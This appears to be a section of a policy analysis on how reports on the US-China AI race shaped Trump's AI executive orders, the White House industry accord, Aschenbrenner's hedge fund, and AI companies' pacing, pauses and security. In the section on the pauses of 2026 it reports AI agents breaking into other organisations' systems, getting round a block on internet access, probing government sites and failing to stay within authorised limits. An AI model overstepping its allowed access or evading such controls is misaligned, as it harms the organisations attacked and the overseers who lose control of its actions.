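Accounts of the other calls conflict. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* says that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called this false. "I still don't know what was in that executive order," he wrote, adding that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*.

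The account from the Post's own source, as relayed by the Greek news site Enikos, may partly reconcile these versions. In it, Trump decided to postpone after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders, spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg among others later on Thursday, and then told his staff that the order couldn't go ahead. Nobody disputes that Sacks called first. If this sequence is right, Musk and Zuckerberg could have confirmed a decision Trump had already made, and their calls would fail the hoop test because they came too late to cause it. Both men had a motive to deny involvement, because the order was popular with voters, but their denials are specific and phone records could refute them.

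Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He also said the order could have been a "blocker" for the economy. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".

The case for Sacks's influence is strong. Trump would probably have signed that afternoon without Sacks's call, because the White House had sent out invitations, some executives were already travelling, and no new fact about AI emerged overnight. Semafor reports that the objectors also had allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Another opponent might therefore have reached Trump in time, but none had stopped the ceremony by Wednesday evening.

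It is much harder to show that the argument about China influenced Trump. Sacks gave him at least three other reasons, and Trump already disliked regulation. The race gave Trump a more acceptable reason to offer reporters than a dislike of rules. It may also have made the call more persuasive, but no available evidence separates its effect from that of the other factors.

### What came back

Trump issued a revised order less than two weeks later. It asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, Cameron reported on 2 June (*Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The review was still voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). An official later told CBS News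 that the framework for sharing models was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

| Version | Must companies take part? | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft | Yes | Government access before release |
| Draft of 21 May | No | Government access up to 90 days before release |
| Order of June | No | Government access up to 30 days before release |
| Accord of 29 September | No | Audits of the company's own controls |

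The lobbying therefore delayed the order by about 12 days and cut the government's time by two-thirds. Sacks was only partly responsible for that cut, since companies had been asking for a shorter window before he called. The largest concession, the change from compulsory to voluntary, came even earlier, during the drafting, and attracted far less attention than the calls.

Officials also circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body for developers of the most advanced models. The order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

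On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of checks: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

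Trump called the accord "morally binding" and the approach "tremendous self-policing". The accord has no enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out, and it doesn't cover the rest of the industry. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. That seems a little strong, because the June order was voluntary too. Under the June order, government experts were to examine the models, whereas under the accord each company hires its own auditor.

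The companies later agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither deadline had passed as of early December.

Companies that had been on different sides in May could all sign the accord because it required little of them. It didn't protect them from everyone in government, though. The FTC is investigating several of them, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned companies against using safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the new Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials whose stated purpose is to keep America in the lead. The group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February.

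### What reports contributed

Anthropic's technical assessment of Mythos is the document most likely to have influenced the May draft, as well as the Beijing talks. In both cases, officials may not have needed it once they knew about the model. Anthropic also favoured the order that resulted from the draft.

More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter that week asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. The draft order was already finished and explicitly ruled out approval. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. Kahn reported the poll on 22 May, the day after the ceremony was called off. The letter or the poll may have helped to revive the order in June by showing that Trump's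 own voters wanted it.

None of the press accounts says that Sacks cited a report, and he had little need for one. He had been making the same argument about American leadership since before he entered government, and Trump had already put it in the title of his AI plan. Years of reports may have helped make the argument so familiar that a caller could rely on it without evidence.

Large American companies already use internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee to check their financial accounts, so the accord's main ideas didn't have to come from an AI report either.

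### A phone call against weeks of drafting

Officials from several departments had negotiated for weeks, and Sacks stopped the result in one morning. He succeeded because he had Trump's phone number and Trump could cancel the ceremony without anyone else's agreement. Think tanks and campaigners rarely have that access at the last moment, when a decision is easiest to reverse.

But when Trump wanted an order after all, his officials could finish it in days because they already had the staff's draft and only had to lower a number in it. People who call to object to a draft seldom have another one ready, so the people who wrote the clauses on testing, confidentiality and licensing still determined most of what the government got in June.

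Access to the president also gets faster results for companies that want to prevent government action. Trump approved action against chip diversion, but the rule took six months, whereas his refusal to sign the testing order took effect at once. A company that opposes a rule may need only the president, while one that wants a rule also needs the officials who will write and enforce it, who are the people most likely to have read a report.

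## What AI companies and investors did in response

AI companies and their investors decide for themselves how much to spend on data centres, how fast to train new models, when to stop, and how well to guard what they have built. Reports on the US-China AI race have made recommendations on all of these decisions. But executives also respond to rivals, customers and accidents, so a company that does what a report recommended may be doing it for one of those reasons.

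### Spending on data centres

Aschenbrenner predicted in "Situational Awareness" that companies would spend enormous sums on computing power, and they have. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count.

Capital spending was already rising before Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024. That April, Meta raised its planned spending for the year to between $35 billion and $40 billion, and Alphabet reported that its quarterly spending had nearly doubled in a year, to $12 billion. Microsoft told investors that demand for AI exceeded its capacity. Aschenbrenner cited such plans, including a rumoured $100 billion data centre for OpenAI, as evidence for his forecast.

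Customers and rivals explain most of what AI companies and investors did next. In July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that spending too little on AI was a much greater risk than spending too much. This is also a race argument, but he was presumably thinking of Microsoft and Amazon rather than China.

### A fund built on an essay

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, is a much better example of people acting on a report. He started it in late 2024 with about $225 million from backers who included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, according to a profile on a German stock-market site, *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026). He had never managed money professionally, so the backers must have relied on the essay and on their impression of him. Without the essay, the fund probably wouldn't have existed.

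The fund, which backed suppliers of AI's chips and power, returned 193 per cent after fees in 2025 and another 439 per cent in the first half of 2026. By early July it had about $45 billion, according to Financial Express' *Very expensive scars*, although the German profile says this included loans and private holdings. Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up* (2026) gives a lower figure of $20 billion in its title. Returns alone would have turned the original $225 million into only about $3.6 billion, so the rest must have come from later investors, gains on their money, and borrowing. Later investors could also go on the fund's high returns, so the essay explains less of their decision to invest than it does for the original investors.

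The borrowing nearly destroyed the fund. Aschenbrenner had put about four dollars into shares for every dollar of capital. At that ratio, a fund loses two-thirds of its capital if the shares fall 17 per cent, and all of it if they fall 25 per cent. In July the memory maker SanDisk fell to less than half its June peak, and other AI hardware stocks dropped too. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that his bets against software companies such as Adobe also went wrong. The banks demanded more collateral. On 30 July, less than a week after Aschenbrenner had been asking investors for more money, the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares in one block. The fund lost 67 per cent that month.

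He blamed the fund's structure, not his thesis about AI. We would expect him to say that, but The Decoder largely agrees, because companies are building the data centres he predicted. Some of the shares he had to sell rose by 20 per cent or more that day. His forecast of demand could be right and his investments could still fail, because share prices already reflected that demand. The losses are therefore weak evidence about whether the essay was correct.

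By the end of September the fund was still up 88.5 per cent for the year, but an investor who joined at the end of June had lost 65 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). Singh's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) reports that the fund had shrunk to around $10 billion, mostly in private companies. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports that Aschenbrenner is considering borrowing again.

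The essay also influenced people who may never have read it. Other investors studied the fund's quarterly filings for clues to the next AI trade, according to The Business Times' *Rise and fall of Situational Awareness*. This attention hurt the fund in July, when traders sold the stocks they associated with it. Aschenbrenner compared the result to a bank run. Investors can find out within weeks that they trusted a forecast too much, but governments may take years, as they did with the missile gap.

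The fund's new holdings fell again in October, partly because investors feared a slowdown in AI development, a fear that Amodei and Altman had added to with their remarks in September, according to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026). On 30 November, shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell within hours of a later essay in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. Investors were reacting to that news rather than to his case for slowing down.

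### How fast to build

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

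The stated reason was therefore competition in general, and the nearest competitors were American. Anthropic openly names China when China is the reason. In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI and mustn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The reasoning behind the rewrite resembles Aschenbrenner's point that only a country with a healthy lead can risk pausing, but Anthropic had watched OpenAI and Google for three years and could have reached that conclusion independently.

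In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, used the letter's phrase and linked to a website of the same name. He wrote that he wanted to slow down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

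By his own account, Amodei rejected a slowdown for years and changed his mind because of what the models did. He took at least the wording from his industry's employees, but he doesn't credit them with the decision. They may still have had an effect through recruitment. In the essay's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. An employer who knows this has a reason to listen when researchers object. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also points out that the researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, which helped make safety concerns mainstream.

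Amodei's willingness to slow down depends on China. He argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses. To protect that lead, he wants limits on chip sales, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also proposes four levels of agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

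*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei's proposal asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if chip controls slow China by more than pacing slows the United States. But the article cites a game-theory paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute on what happens when the leader pauses and the follower sprints. In the paper's model, the follower stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when its chip supply falls. If the model is right, Amodei should have written more than a single sentence about sharing evidence of danger with Beijing.

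Bauschard asks what it means to lead, since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones. This is a serious problem for Amodei's rule, because a company can't slow down by the length of a lead that no one can measure. In the sequel, though, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. On those figures, American rivals leave Anthropic less room to slow down than China does.

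The Chinese state newspaper China Daily called the September proposal "a response to Chinese competition", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Amodei's call for chip limits somewhat supports this reading, but the reading doesn't explain why he would also ask his own company to slow down.

### What the companies promised

In the September essay, Anthropic committed to one step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman quickly agreed that the industry had to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would match the commitment. The best explanation for his promise is that a rival had made the commitment first, though Altman also said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

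Part of Anthropic's plan was under way a month before the essay. The evaluation group METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. This finding supports one of Amodei's two reasons, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but says they aren't getting the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets.

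Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-regulation by the industry. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. The leading company does have something to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position.

On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, and cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He apparently thought each company could judge its own models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's essay, but Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Their opposing statements seem to have made less difference to what their companies built than one would expect.

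### The pauses of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. In the summer of 2026 two leading laboratories stopped some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April. Given the timing, OpenAI's accident may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records. OpenAI described its response in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic did so in a post of 31 August. The table adds two later decisions.

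| Company | What it stopped | Stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run | Safety after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests; riskier training environments | Breaches of three organisations | Several weeks for the training environments |
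| OpenAI, September | Most work with tools on its most capable models | Agents evading internet restrictions | Until it has better safeguards |
| Anthropic, autumn | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment | At least six weeks |

The incidents clearly led companies to stop some of their work, which years of letters had not done. METR and Redwood Research published their reports on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, so those reports can't have caused it. OpenAI also had the larger incident and stopped more of its work, which is consistent with the incidents being the cause.

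But the summer pauses were short and covered only part of each company's work. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. On 20 September another of its agents got round a block on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then announced the wider pause. The Associated Press connects that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites, so both accounts attribute it to an incident. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

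Reports may have helped the companies understand what the incidents meant. Someone who had never heard of misaligned agents could have seen the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary security lapse with little damage. Amodei writes that it would be easy to dismiss the attack for that reason, and he relied on METR's investigation to explain why he didn't. He had also been studying AI risk since 2016.

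Anthropic's autumn delay is harder to explain. The company moved the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei says that no security incident or credible fear of one caused the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He calls six weeks "very substantial" given how close American companies are to each other.

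Tech Trenches points out that no outsider can confirm the original date. The best evidence that Anthropic moved it is the company's share prospectus of 26 October, which listed the delay among the risks to investors. A false statement there could have had legal consequences. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei presented it in an essay as a first step towards his proposed law. Meanwhile, the company had released new models in September and November.

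The essay did include a new rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If there are six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and extreme capability, as he supposes, the rule would add only 84 days in total. Amodei calls the rule a small first step and an experiment.

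OpenAI published its own statement the same day, asking for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The statement did not specify a threshold or a date.

### Guarding the models

Several companies improved their security after Aschenbrenner and Saunders warned in 2024 about theft from OpenAI. Anthropic had started earlier, with a 2023 policy that made better protection of model weights a condition of training more dangerous models.

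The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see its algorithms, installed fingerprint scanners, and kept its systems off the internet by default. The work began in 2024, so the former employees' warnings may have helped. But competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek explains the stricter measures better than an essay does, because OpenAI sped up the work after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models.

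Anthropic introduced tougher protection for its model weights in May 2025, including limits on how fast data could leave its network. It did so because it couldn't rule out that its new model would help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic didn't promise that the new standard would stop the most capable government hackers, so the change didn't address Aschenbrenner's warning about them.

There is clearer evidence that a think-tank report influenced Google. In May 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five levels of security. When Google DeepMind revised its safety framework in February 2025, it used RAND's levels to say how well it should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. This shows that the company adopted RAND's terms, but establishing whether it also built better defences because of them would require internal budgets or plans.

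Ideas also reached the companies through people. Tarun Chhabra, who had done the most to turn chip controls into a rule under Biden, later joined Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that in September 2025 Anthropic had barred companies majority-owned by owners based in restricted regions such as China from using its services, wherever the companies were located. He said no other frontier company had gone that far. The ban makes distillation harder and loses Anthropic some sales, but it does not prevent physical theft or hacking.

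Anthropic's most expensive security decision was to delay pretraining in 2026, partly to harden its defences against theft. It has moved sensitive models to isolated computing clusters and addressed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. We can't tell from the number of vulnerabilities addressed how many remain, so a successful defence against skilled outside testers would be better evidence of the company's security.

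These changes came more than two years after "Situational Awareness", and there are more immediate explanations. Anthropic's models had become much more dangerous to lose, and in April an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos on the day the company announced it. Amodei denies that any incident caused the delay in training, but he doesn't attribute it to a report either. The former employees were right about the weakness early on, but the companies seem to have spent heavily on it only once they had more to lose.

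### OpenAI's departure agreements

Former employees changed OpenAI's conduct much faster in May 2024, in a dispute over departure agreements that was unrelated to China. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had risked losing their shares by refusing to sign, and Kokotajlo had made his refusal public. Staff who did sign weren't allowed to mention the agreement.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported the terms on 17 May. Altman replied the next day that he was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that it was already changing its paperwork. He also said he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and his signature. By 23 May OpenAI was telling former employees that they could keep their shares, and was releasing most of them from the promise.

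This is close to conclusive evidence that reporting changed what a company did. OpenAI had used the terms for years and withdrew them within a week of the first article. Two senior safety figures, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left that week, which added to the pressure, but their departures don't explain why OpenAI changed this clause. Altman may well have been right that a revision was under way, but the company did not contact former staff about agreements they had already signed until Vox had published them. Piper deserves much of the credit, though she depended on former employees who were willing to talk and hand over documents.

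The employees had several advantages that people who write race reports lack. They were describing a contract, which anyone could check, whereas race reports forecast what China or a future machine will do. OpenAI could easily fix the problem with a letter. Its current staff cared about the outcome because they would leave one day too. And Google gained nothing when OpenAI gave way, but it would gain time if OpenAI delayed a training run by six weeks.
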